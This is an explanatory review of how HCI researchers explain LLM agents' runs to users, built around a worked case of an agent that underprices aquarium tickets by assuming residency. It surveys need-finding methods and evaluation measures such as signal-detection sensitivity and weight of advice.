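# Explaining LLM agents to the people who use them: methods, evidence and the problem of opaque model internals

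## What an LLM agent does and what its users cannot see

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a few letters at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. It plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results, and continues until its output marks the task as complete. Coding agents write and run programs, research agents compile reports, and computer-use agents click through websites to compare prices or place orders. The user receives a result and a short message, and has to decide whether to rely on them.

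That decision is hard to make well without knowing what the agent did and why. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who design computer systems around their users and test the designs with them, have built several kinds of explanation to help. But an agent's run can be very long, and most of it does not interest the user. The agent is also built around a model that works by arithmetic on billions of numbers, and specialists can only partly explain that arithmetic in human terms.

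### The agent loop

LLM agents follow the same simple cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A run begins when the user types a request. The software around the model then builds a prompt, the full text that the model will receive, with the request as its last item. Codex puts general instructions, a description of each available tool, rules about which commands need the user's permission, and details of the computer's current folder and settings before the request. The user therefore writes very little of the text the model responds to.

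The software sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. One of Codex's tools only records and updates a plan. The software, not the model, runs the tool. It then appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, so that the next response can take the result into account. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. This final message is the agent's self-report, and it may be a single line, such as "The requested file is now in place." A coding agent's main output, however, is often the code it has changed on the user's machine.

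One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each depending on what came before. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Codex receives this reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decode. Users therefore cannot read the full reasoning behind a given step, even though Codex's own code is open to inspection.

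The agent pipeline is the model together with its prompts, memory, tools, any other agents, and the code that connects them. The action log is the software's record of tool calls, which the agent does not write. The trace is what the user sees of a run, typically some mix of the plan, actions, running commentary, summaries and screenshots.

### Fifty children and six adults

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people also see the options an agent passed over. It opens with an invented case in which a teacher planning a school trip asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults. The teacher gives the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. When the agent returns a price, the teacher looks through its actions, checks that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget,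 and tells the agent to buy. When the group arrives, the aquarium asks for more money because the agent had priced the tickets as if all the children were state residents, which they were not.

In 2026 the New England Aquarium's *Tickets* page lists admission at $39.95 for an adult and $30.95 for a child, with $5 off each ticket for residents of the six New England states. The trip costs $1,537.20 with the discount on the children's tickets only and $1,787.20 without it, so the teacher will be $250 short if they bring the lower amount and the discount doesn't apply. The aquarium suspends the discount on summer weekends and holidays, so an agent that quotes the lower price has also made an assumption about the date.

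In the teacher's case, the loop might run as follows. The prompt contains the teacher's question. The model requests a web search, and the software runs it and adds the results to the prompt. The model then requests the aquarium's ticket page, and the software adds the page's text, which includes both the resident and the ordinary price. Next, the model requests a calculation that uses the resident price for the children. After receiving the result, the model writes in its self-report that the tickets cost $1,537.20.

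Nothing in this run is false, but no line shows that the agent made a decision. The request was underspecified, and the agent made the missing choice when it wrote down a number. A careful teacher could confirm every step of a trace that read "opened ticket page, found child price, computed total", but could not catch the problem without knowing that a second price existed. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and their co-authors call such an answer task-valid, because it satisfies everything in the request, but not user-valid, because it is wrong for this particular user. A more capable agent would not necessarily do better, because only the teacher knows the missing fact.

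The action log, by contrast, would contain the text of the ticket page, including both prices, so the teacher could in principle find them there. But the log of even a modest run contains many pages of website text and tool output, and agent products instead show users a trace that leaves most of this out.

The model's choice of the resident price depended on its internals, which are its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt). Neither the log nor the trace contains these. The model may have used the resident price because it came first on the page, or because a group of fifty children and six adults resembled a local school outing in the text it learned from. The record of the run doesn't show which explanation, if either, is correct. If the model had written a reason, that reason might not have matched the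 computation.

Something very close to the hypothetical aquarium teacher's case has happened with a real agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, the opposite of the assumption in the teacher's case. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In six runs the agent also could not find the youth price and estimated it, and three participants overlooked that. The participants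 were familiar with agents and could see a plan, a list of actions, summaries and screenshots.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency, interpretability and explainability are different things, though researchers use the words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Transparency is how much a system discloses about its state, reasoning and actions. Interpretability is the study of a model's internals to learn how it computes. Explainability means telling a person why a system did something, in a form the person can use.

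The aquarium case shows how transparency, interpretability and explanation differ. An agent that displayed its entire log would be highly transparent, but the teacher would probably still have missed the second price. An interpretability researcher with access to the model might work out which activations led it to choose $25.95 a child, but the teacher could not use the finding. A useful explanation would be one sentence: "This total assumes that the children live in New England, and if they do not, it rises by $250."

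Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, does not guarantee usefulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that LLMs give of their own answers, points out that an explanation can track a model's decision process correctly and still be too technical, or too far from the user's task, to support a decision. It recommends that researchers test for both. Conversely, the sentence about New England would help the teacher even though it doesn't explain why the model made the assumption.

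Well before LLMs, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines such as aircraft and robots, had a scheme for what an agent should disclose. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, comprehends it, and then anticipates what will happen next. The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model of 2014 gives the agent's display three matching levels: its current state, goals and actions; the reasons for them, including the constraints it is working under; and the outcomes it expects. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, includes the chance of failure and any uncertainty about the outcome in the third level. For the teacher, the first level would be a note that the agent is reading the ticket page, the second a note that it is applying the resident price, and the third a total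 with a warning that it may be too low. Designers can use the scheme as a checklist, but following it does not guarantee that users will understand the display. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) adopts the three levels but stresses that awareness also depends on timing, the user's attention and the demands of the task. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) objects that the original model covers only what the human operator knows about the agent and neglects what the agent knows about the human. That objection fits the aquarium case well, because the error there came from a gap in the agent's information about the teacher.

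### Why explanations of single predictions do not cover a run

Explainable AI (XAI) developed around systems unlike LLM agents. A typical one takes a loan application and returns a single decision, and the natural question is which parts of the application drove that decision. LIME, a widely used method, makes many small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another method, divides credit for the prediction among the input's features by averaging each feature's contribution over the combinations in which it could be present or absent. Methods that assign credit in this way are called attribution methods.

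Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, state the contrast with agents formally. A predictor is a fixed mapping y = f(x), and an explanation concerns one input x and one output y. An agent's run is a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes, including any tool call, and o_t is what it observes in return. Success or failure depends on the whole sequence. An early mistake can go unnoticed through several reasonable steps before it ruins the result.

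Attribution applied to the teacher's request would presumably give weight to the numbers 50 and 6 and to the ages. It could give none to residency, which the request does not mention. The price that decided the answer entered the run later, from a web page the agent chose to open. Chaduvula and colleagues allow that applying LIME or SHAP at each step instead can be informative, but this also requires the actions that were available to the agent, the state on which its choice depended, and some way to combine the separate results into an account of the run. Explaining a step means saying why the agent took that action at that point rather than another available one, and a score for each input word does not do this.

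They also ran experiments, first on a conventional task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT, where attribution worked reasonably well. When they slightly altered the input to a simple word-based classifier, the ranking of influential words stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical. For a small neural network it was 0.61. They then took 50 runs of an agent that handles airline customers' requests in a test called TAU-bench, and had a second language model read each run and mark whether the agent had broken each of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or keeping consistent track of the situation. It marked the agent as having lost track of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They trained a simple model to predict success from each run's six marks and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked the kinds of error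 by importance across all the runs but did not show where any particular run had gone wrong.

The formal argument is a better reason than this last result to think that agents need a different kind of explanation. Six yes-or-no marks contain no information about steps, so no method applied to them could have shown at which step a run failed. The experiment also never tried attribution on the agent's own language model. The sample is small, and its counts are inconsistent. The two percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes for the same test.

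Explainable planning, the earlier line of research on which *Mind the Prompt* (2026) draws, explains whole sequences of actions. Those plans come from formal planning programs, which start from an explicit list of goals, states and permitted actions, so other software can look up what a given step is for. An LLM agent's plan, however, is more text generated by the same model, and may not be based on any such list. Other researchers are now extending attribution to entire runs, to identify which instruction, tool result or stored memory led to a given action. According to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), these methods lack a common format for the runs of different agents, and researchers cannot yet compare them consistently.

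### Human-centred explainable AI

Human-centred explainable AI (HCXAI) starts with who needs an explanation and why. An engineer repairing the ticket agent may want the complete log, while the teacher wants to know whether to pay.

The approach has had a regular workshop since 2021 at CHI, the leading HCI conference. The first meeting focused on how to evaluate explanations. The second, in 2022, also covered the harm that explanations can do. For that workshop, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues subtitled *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI" (a black box is a system whose workings outsiders cannot see). The third workshop looked at the stages of an AI system's life, from development to use. By the fourth, in 2024, LLMs were in wide use, and the organisers asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan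 and Riedl, 2024) argued that it is becoming less realistic for people who are not AI experts. *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) put LLM benchmarks, hallucinated explanations and audits on the 2025 agenda.

The sixth workshop, at CHI 2026 in Barcelona, was about agents. Its organisers conceded that even the broader frameworks of the earlier meetings do not work well for systems that plan over many steps, use tools with real consequences and coordinate with other systems. They argued that users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could trigger, the risks involved, and why a response takes as long as it does.

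*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper from that workshop, makes the related argument that an agent working on its own needs less routine back-and-forth with its user but should give more explanation, because it acts without waiting for instructions. The paper proposes three kinds of explanation, labelled action-process, uncertainty and coordination, and suggests letting users decide which to see and when. The teacher most needed the uncertainty kind, a warning that the total depended on where the children lived. Letting users choose has a limit here, because a teacher who does not know that residency affects the price has no reason to ask about it.

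## How designers find out what people need explained

A designer who wants to improve the aquarium agent has to work out what to tell the teacher. Asking the teacher helps only partly, because people can describe what confused them and what they would like to see, but not problems they never noticed. HCI researchers therefore combine several methods, usually starting with open conversation and then showing participants something concrete to react to.

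### Interviews and recalled incidents

Most projects begin with semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares some questions and follows up on the answers. A useful technique is to ask about a critical incident, a specific occasion when something went notably well or badly. "Tell me about the last time an agent got something wrong" produces a sequence of events, including what the person checked and did next, whereas "What do you think about AI transparency?" tends to produce opinions.

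In *Let's Get You Hired*, a project on explaining hiring decisions (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025), a job seeker described being rejected three times by the same employer for a manager's job. The hiring manager eventually told the applicant that the recruiter thought they had never managed people, although they had done so as a senior staff engineer. This incident is much more useful to a designer than a general wish for feedback, because it shows that the applicant needed to know how the recruiter had read a job title.

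For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents divide up a task and exchange messages. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five had roles such as product manager or designer. They disagreed about what transparency meant. One wanted to see what an agent knew at every moment, because bad information could enter at any point. Another wanted products to list what they cannot do. A third thought it was too early to offer ordinary users much transparency, and that developers needed it first for debugging.

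The catch-22 in the title is one participant's description of the problem. Organisations need transparency to trust these systems in the long run, but early on they mainly want proof that the systems work, so transparency is not a priority when it would be easiest to build in. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. All 13 participants worked for the same company and built the systems they used, so the study can't show whether people who only use agents want the same things.

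In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots and apps that describe photographs. When an app made a mistake, participants often blamed their own photography. They could not see the object, so they had no easy way to tell a bad photo from a bad answer. Some had developed their own checks. One scanned the barcode on a can and compared the result with the app's description, while another took three or four pictures from different angles. For money or documents, one participant would give up on the app and call a human volunteer. Participants also liked being able to challenge an answer, for example by asking whether a shirt was really red.

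Sakib and colleagues conclude from this that an explanation should indicate whether an error came from the input or the model. They extend the point to agents, noting that users can't check a scheduling decision by taking photos from different angles, and that a volunteer can do little to help once the agent has sent a message. That seems right, but the participants were describing chatbots and image tools, not agents.

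People can only recall errors they noticed, which is the main weakness of relying on recalled incidents. The ten Magentic-UI participants who missed the agent's assumption about the Seattle family could not have mentioned it in an interview a week later. People also don't report AI failures that they blame on themselves, such as when they think they took a bad photo.

### Lists of questions

Designers can also show people a list of things they might want to know. The best-known list is the XAI Question Bank. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) developed it in *Questioning the AI* on the principle that an explanation is an answer to a question. They surveyed existing explanation methods, wrote down the questions each could answer, and added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which gave nine types of question. The last column of the table below applies these types to the aquarium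 run.

| Type | What it asks about a prediction | What the teacher might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What data did the system learn from? | Which web pages did it use? |
| Output | What does the system produce, and how should I use it? | Is this a quote or a final price? |
| Performance | How reliable is it? | How often does it get group prices wrong? |
| How | How does it work in general? | How does it work out a group price? |
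| Why | Why this result? | Why is a child's ticket $25.95? |
| Why not | Why not another result? | Why didn't the adults get a discount too? |
| What if | What happens if something changes? | What if ten of the children live in another state? |
| How to be that | What would have to change to get a different result? | What would bring the total below $1,500? |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the result? | Would it cost the same on a Saturday in July? |

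Liao and her co-authors turned the types into cards and interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Participants first listed questions their users asked, then went through the cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 led to five new forms of question, including ones about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean. Participants often gave a high ranking to questions about why the system had produced a particular result. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance near the bottom, partly because they doubted that accuracy figures or confidence scores would help users decide what to do.

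The Question Bank therefore began with what algorithms could already explain, and its additions came from designers, not users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) tested it with users. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an AI image-search tool while thinking aloud. They were not asked what they wanted explained. The researchers matched the transcripts to the existing questions and had to add 11, including which museum an image came from, what a button did, whether the system was learning from the user's activity, and who was responsible for the system. They also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, because the same remark could count as asking how the system makes predictions or what its overall logic is.

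Researchers have published dozens of frameworks for explainability, but designers do not necessarily use the popular ones. The paper that introduced the Question Bank had 434 citations by May 2023, but Sipos and colleagues found that many papers mentioned the Question Bank only in a literature review or a theoretical argument, and only a few had used it to study what users need.

The bank is also harder to apply to agents, because it was designed around systems that return a prediction. A teacher might ask "Will it pay before I agree?" or "What has it assumed about us?", and neither question fits easily into the table. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, had a similar problem when they worked with a team building a crime-analysis tool. Its users had to set up their own models, so they asked about configuration, which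 the bank did not cover. The paper recommends dividing a complex system into steps or scenarios and collecting questions about each one separately.

It helps to collect users' questions before engineers decide what the system should record, because a system can only answer from information it has kept. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a dataset of user questions partly for this reason. An aquarium agent that saved the total but discarded the text of the ticket page could not later tell the teacher whether the page had listed another price.

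### Scenarios and co-design

People find it hard to ask questions about a system they have never used. A scenario, a short story about someone using it, gives them something to ask about. In co-design, participants also help invent the system, usually by sketching it. This produces ideas and requirements from the people affected, but a sketch can't establish whether an idea is technically possible or would help.

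Bhattacharya and Verbert held hour-long sessions with four job seekers, who discussed the difficulties of applying for jobs, tried ChatGPT and Gemini, and sketched their preferred system on an online whiteboard. The same four then commented on a rough prototype. The researchers identified five requirements from the sessions: a score for job fit, with reasons; suggested changes to the CV; a recruiter's view; a mentor's view; and balanced comments for interview preparation. One participant complained that ChatGPT was too positive. Another suggested that if an AI recruiter and an AI mentor disagreed, a third AI could moderate the debate.

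The researchers built almost exactly that, a chatbot with recruiter, mentor and moderator agents. Twenty job seekers tried it and rated it more actionable, trustworthy and fair than conventional hiring, which is a fairly low bar because employers often give no reasons for a rejection. The recruiter agent also only simulates a recruiter, so the system meets a need close to the one the sessions identified, but not that need itself. The agent could have warned the staff engineer that their CV did not make their management experience obvious, but it could not have told them why that employer had turned them down.

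### Probes and simulated agents

A design probe is something researchers show to participants to provoke a reaction, without necessarily intending to build it. Probes can be working software, like those Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues made with Magentic-UI, or as simple as a comic strip.

*Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (Mathur, Zubatiy et al., 2026) used storyboards to study what older adults want from a conversational assistant at home. The 23 participants, aged 65 to 78, were eleven couples in which one partner had mild cognitive impairment, and one person with the same condition who took part alone. In the storyboards, a robot called Rosey either gives a routine reminder, such as to stretch, or raises an alarm, such as smoke in the kitchen. The older person asks why, and Rosey gives one of four answers. In the smoke story, Rosey cites an earlier conversation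 about a stove left on, the smoke detector, the person having walked away from their cooking, or its own 95% confidence. Participants discussed and rated all four answers for one reminder and one emergency.

For reminders, answers that drew on earlier conversations received the largest share of positive ratings, and participants described them as caring. For emergencies, answers that used sensor readings did best. One participant said they would be angry if Rosey were "too sweet" while the kitchen might be on fire. Confidence scores came last in both cases, which matches what the IBM designers had said about their users. Several participants wanted to know what the percentage was based on.

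One woman was surprised that she had chosen different kinds of explanation for the two situations. If the researchers had only asked her how an assistant should explain itself, she would probably have given one answer for both, which is a good argument for using probes. But the storyboards only covered cases where Rosey was right. One participant asked what would happen if a smartwatch reported the wrong heart rate, and the researchers left questions of accuracy to later work. Participants also said they would want to ask follow-up questions, which a storyboard doesn't allow.

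A prototype with a simulated agent can avoid this last limit. In the simplest version, the designer scripts the agent's run, so every participant sees the same steps and mistake. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden researcher writes the agent's replies while the participant believes, or pretends, that they come from software. A designer could show teachers a scripted aquarium run containing the resident price, let them question the agent, and have a colleague answer from the action log. The designer would learn which questions teachers ask, in what order, and when they agree to pay.

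The method has a serious weakness for LLM agents. The hidden researcher knows where the price came from and can explain it honestly, but a real model might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its computation. A design that works well with a human playing the agent could therefore mislead people when a model replaces the human.

### From transcripts to requirements

Researchers usually use thematic analysis to interpret the hours of recordings these methods produce. They label each relevant passage with a short code, group similar codes into themes, and discuss disagreements. Naik and colleagues produced 89 codes from nine hours of interviews, and three researchers spent seven weeks refining them. This kind of analysis identifies the needs that came up, but it can't measure how common each one is, because the samples are small and researchers choose participants for their experience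 rather than at random.

A designer still has to turn themes into requirements. Liao, Pribić and colleagues did this with a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. They asked nine doctors and research nurses what questions they would want the system to answer and, for each one, why they wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. The participants gave 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked what they could do about it.

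The team analysed users' reasons for asking separately from their questions, because people can ask the same question for different reasons. The team derived five requirements from this analysis, one of which was to help users find the most practical next step for a patient. An early design fell short of this requirement. It used an algorithm that finds which changes would most reduce the predicted risk, and its suggestions included changing the patient's medical history, which no doctor can do. The engineers then excluded features that nobody can change, and the team linked others to resources, such as a page for ordering a pneumonia vaccine.

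The aquarium case can go through the same steps. Suppose that a designer shows several teachers the run and collects the questions in the table. Asked why a child's ticket costs $25.95, what happens if ten children live elsewhere, and whether a Saturday in July costs the same, teachers would probably give one underlying reason: they do not want to owe money at the door. Others might say that they need to justify the cost to the school, or that they are worried about the agent paying too soon. Those reasons suggest four requirements:

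1. Before asking for approval, the agent states every assumption that affects the total and how much money depends on it.
2. The teacher can correct an assumption and see the new total.
3. Each price links to the relevant part of the aquarium's page and appears next to the other prices for the same ticket.
4. The agent buys nothing until the teacher has approved the current total.

For the first two, the agent could show that the total is $1,537.20 plus $5 for each child who lives outside New England. If ten do, the trip costs $1,587.20. The agent needs to warn about the summer-weekend rule separately.

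Meeting the third and fourth requirements is mostly ordinary software engineering, provided the log keeps the text of the page. The first is much harder to meet, because the log doesn't identify the residency assumption as a decision. In their guide for matching questions to techniques, Liao, Pribić and colleagues suggest LIME or SHAP for "Why" questions, but neither would help with residency. Engineers would need a way to compare what the price depends on with what the teacher said.

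It might be simpler for the agent to ask where the children live before it starts. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* notes that many agents begin work even when the request leaves out important details, and suggests that they may need more conversation at the start. A study of explanation needs can reasonably conclude that users need the agent to ask a question instead of giving an explanation.

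Interview themes can also be turned into explanations more directly. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews and found that they looked for cues such as first-hand detail and a coherent story. The researchers put these cues into instructions for an LLM, which then used them to explain the decisions of a fake-review detector. In a comparison with 166 participants, people found these explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than highlighted words.

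An explanation that follows the reader's own reasoning can be persuasive, but it may not describe the detector's reasoning, and the reader cannot tell whether it does. The teacher already expects children to pay less because of their age, so "I used the child price" would fit that expectation and leave the residency assumption hidden.

### Explanations people do not look for

Nearly all of these methods involve asking people what they want to know, or giving them explanations and asking what they think. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that people using AI systems are much more selective about which explanations they seek. The argument is based on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's psychological theory that people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their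 understanding. They may actively avoid the information if an estimate is negative, and they don't bother to seek it if the estimate is zero.

People also make these estimates badly. Someone who trusts an automated system too much will see little use in checking it. Someone using a financial planning assistant might skip the section on assumptions because reading it would make them anxious. People who have used an assistant for weeks may think they already know how it works. A user can also make the opposite mistake and keep asking a forecasting agent to explain a bad forecast, feeling more in control each time even though they can't change the outcome.

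All of this could apply to the teacher. The agent has usually been right, the booking is nearly finished, and the teacher knows how children's tickets work. Opening a panel labelled "Assumptions" would seem to the teacher to offer only a small chance of bad news and more work. Yet in an interview, the same teacher might sincerely say that an agent should always list its assumptions.

This is a position paper with no new data, so it does not show how often people behave this way with agents. The interviews with builders offer some support, since one builder said that people usually don't care about transparency until it is relevant to them. The older adults and blind participants, by contrast, wanted to ask plenty of follow-up questions. But the studies had asked them to think about AI explanations, and some of them depended on these tools for things they could not easily check themselves.

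If Beretta and Rinzivillo are right, asking people what they want explained will overstate demand for some explanations and miss demand for others. People may request details they would never open at home, and they are unlikely to request information that would worry them or that they think they already have. Designers can partly correct for this by watching people work without mentioning explanations, as Sipos and colleagues did, and by recording which explanations people open in a working prototype. They can also show participants the consequences of an error. For example, a teacher who has just watched a scripted run end with a $250 bill at the aquarium door is better able to say what the agent should have told them.

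By the same argument, an assumption that can cost the teacher money should appear next to the total, not behind a "show details" button.

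## How explanations are tested with people

A note beside the total about the New England assumption would probably help the teacher, but a designer can't be sure. The teacher might correct the assumption, read the note and pay anyway, or never look at it. To find out, researchers have to choose who takes part, what participants do and what to measure. These choices can change the result. In one experiment on judging meals, changing the question participants answered reversed which kind of explanation they preferred.

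### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the system. Researchers might compare the diagnoses doctors make with and without an explanation. Teachers might book trips for their own classes with the ticket agent, and researchers would count how many paid the wrong amount. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with human-written ones, which shows how much a good explanation could help. Such studies are expensive, and specialists have little time for them.

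In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, so almost anyone can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a property they believe makes an explanation good, such as how few factors it mentions. For the ticket agent, a program could check whether each trace contains the word "resident". But a trace could pass with one mention halfway down a long list of actions, where a teacher would probably miss it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation works best once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

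They did not establish which simplified tasks and which computed properties predict results in real use. This is a problem for research on agents, because participants rarely have anything at stake. In the Magentic-UI study, for example, participants looked up prices for a fictional family.

### Predicting the agent and finding its mistakes

If someone understands how a system works, they should be able to predict what it will do. A researcher could show teachers three runs of the ticket agent, then describe a new request and ask which price the agent will use. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) recommends collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction, and using more than one test of understanding because the results can disagree. In an earlier experiment, for example, people controlled a simulated industrial process well while holding mistaken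 ideas about how it worked.

Prediction is a less natural test of explanations for LLM agents. An agent may take different steps when given the same request twice, so even someone who understands it well will sometimes predict wrongly. A teacher could also correctly predict that the agent will use the resident price but not realise that this is a mistake.

Finding errors is closer to what the teacher needs to do. Researchers put a known error into otherwise correct material and ask participants whether anything is wrong (detection) and where (localisation). Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) used this method in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* to compare six ways of laying out an LLM's reasoning. They started with 140 arithmetic, factual and logic problems and kept the 27 that the model had answered correctly in all six layouts. They then used nine of these problems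 to make 42 versions that each contained one wrong calculation or false premise, and checked the versions by hand.

Participants had to point to the faulty step and choose the type of error from five options, three of which were never the right answer. This made it harder to score well just by suspecting that something was wrong. Participants also saw correct reasoning, so the researchers could count false alarms. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because someone who reports an error every time will catch every planted one.

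Planted errors are easier to study than natural ones because the researcher knows where they are and every participant can see the same errors. One natural error in the Magentic-UI study, an estimated youth price, appeared in only some runs, so only some participants had a chance to notice it.

But planted errors can also be unrepresentative. Lim and colleagues may have selected easy problems by keeping only those that the model solved in every layout. Each planted error was confined to a single step, which was necessary for participants to locate it. The aquarium run contains no false step, so a teacher who was good at finding wrong calculations might still miss the residency assumption.

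### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Researchers often measure reliance, which is what people do with an AI's output. A useful study counts both overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, such as rejecting a right one.

Suppose an agent prices 100 school trips and gets 80 right. A person decides whether to accept each price without seeing explanations, then does the same for a similar set of trips with explanations. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right price or rejects a wrong one.

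| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right prices accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong prices accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| All prices accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 81 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 0.92 |

The person makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions without explanations and 78 + 3 = 81 with them. A researcher who counted only how often the person accepted the agent's prices would see a rise from 90 to 95 and might call the explanations a success.

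The last row shows how well the person distinguishes right prices from wrong ones, separately from how willing they are to accept prices in general. The formula comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right prices the person accepts, F is the share of wrong prices they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero would mean that the person could not tell right prices from wrong ones. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.645 − 0.524, or about 1.12. With them, it is z(0.975) − z(0.85) = 1.960 − 1.036, or about 0.92. In this example, the explanations made the person more willing to accept prices and slightly worse at telling which ones to accept.

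The number of correct decisions hardly changes, partly because the agent is usually right, but the costs could change much more. If each wrong price leaves a school $250 short, the three extra mistakes cost $750, whereas wrongly rejecting a correct price might add only a few minutes of checking.

People also do more with an explanation than accept or reject it. A teacher who rejects a price still needs the correct one. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. It lists 60 actions, including asking the system for more information, phoning a pharmacist and changing one's mind, and links them to 12 kinds of information. It suggests that designers write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take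 it. For the note about New England, the intended action would be to correct the children's residency and look at the new total. The interviewees saw only a static picture of a system, so the list records what they wanted to do, and they might behave differently in practice.

### Weight of advice and mental effort

When an answer is a number, people often move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

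weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 20, the agent's advice is 60 and the person's final estimate is 50, the weight of advice is 30/40 = 0.75. If the final estimate is 32 instead, the weight is 12/40 = 0.30. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely.

The measure shows how much the advice influenced someone, but not whether that much influence was justified. The person who moved to 50 did better if the true figure is 60, but the person who moved to 32 did better if it is 25. The formula can also give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 59, receives advice of 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3. If they start at 60, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

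Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured weight of advice in their *Agentic Path Maps* experiment by asking people for estimates before and after they saw an AI's analysis of a dataset. The question had no single correct answer, because experts had written several defensible analyses with different results. In one of two tasks, the researchers therefore showed each participant a single analysis with an extreme result and treated a high weight on it as overreliance. They had not planned to exclude outliers, but removed weights below −0.5 and above 1.5 because the data contained much larger outliers than their pilot had.

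They also gave participants a questionnaire with five items on each of three kinds of cognitive load, or mental effort. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, extraneous load from how the information is presented, and germane load from productive effort to understand it. For the teacher, complicated ticket rules would add to intrinsic load, a badly arranged panel to extraneous load, and working out which rules apply to the class to germane load. A display that takes more effort isn't necessarily worse, because people may need to make that effort to catch a mistake. However, psychologists are still refining the idea of germane load, and people may not be good at telling these kinds of effort apart.

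### Rating scales for trust and satisfaction

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, devised by Hoffman and colleagues, people rate eight statements on a five-point scale. A version in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) includes "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." People who agree believe they know how it works, but they may be wrong.

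To measure trust, researchers most often use a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven of the items express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12 into a single trust score, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust.

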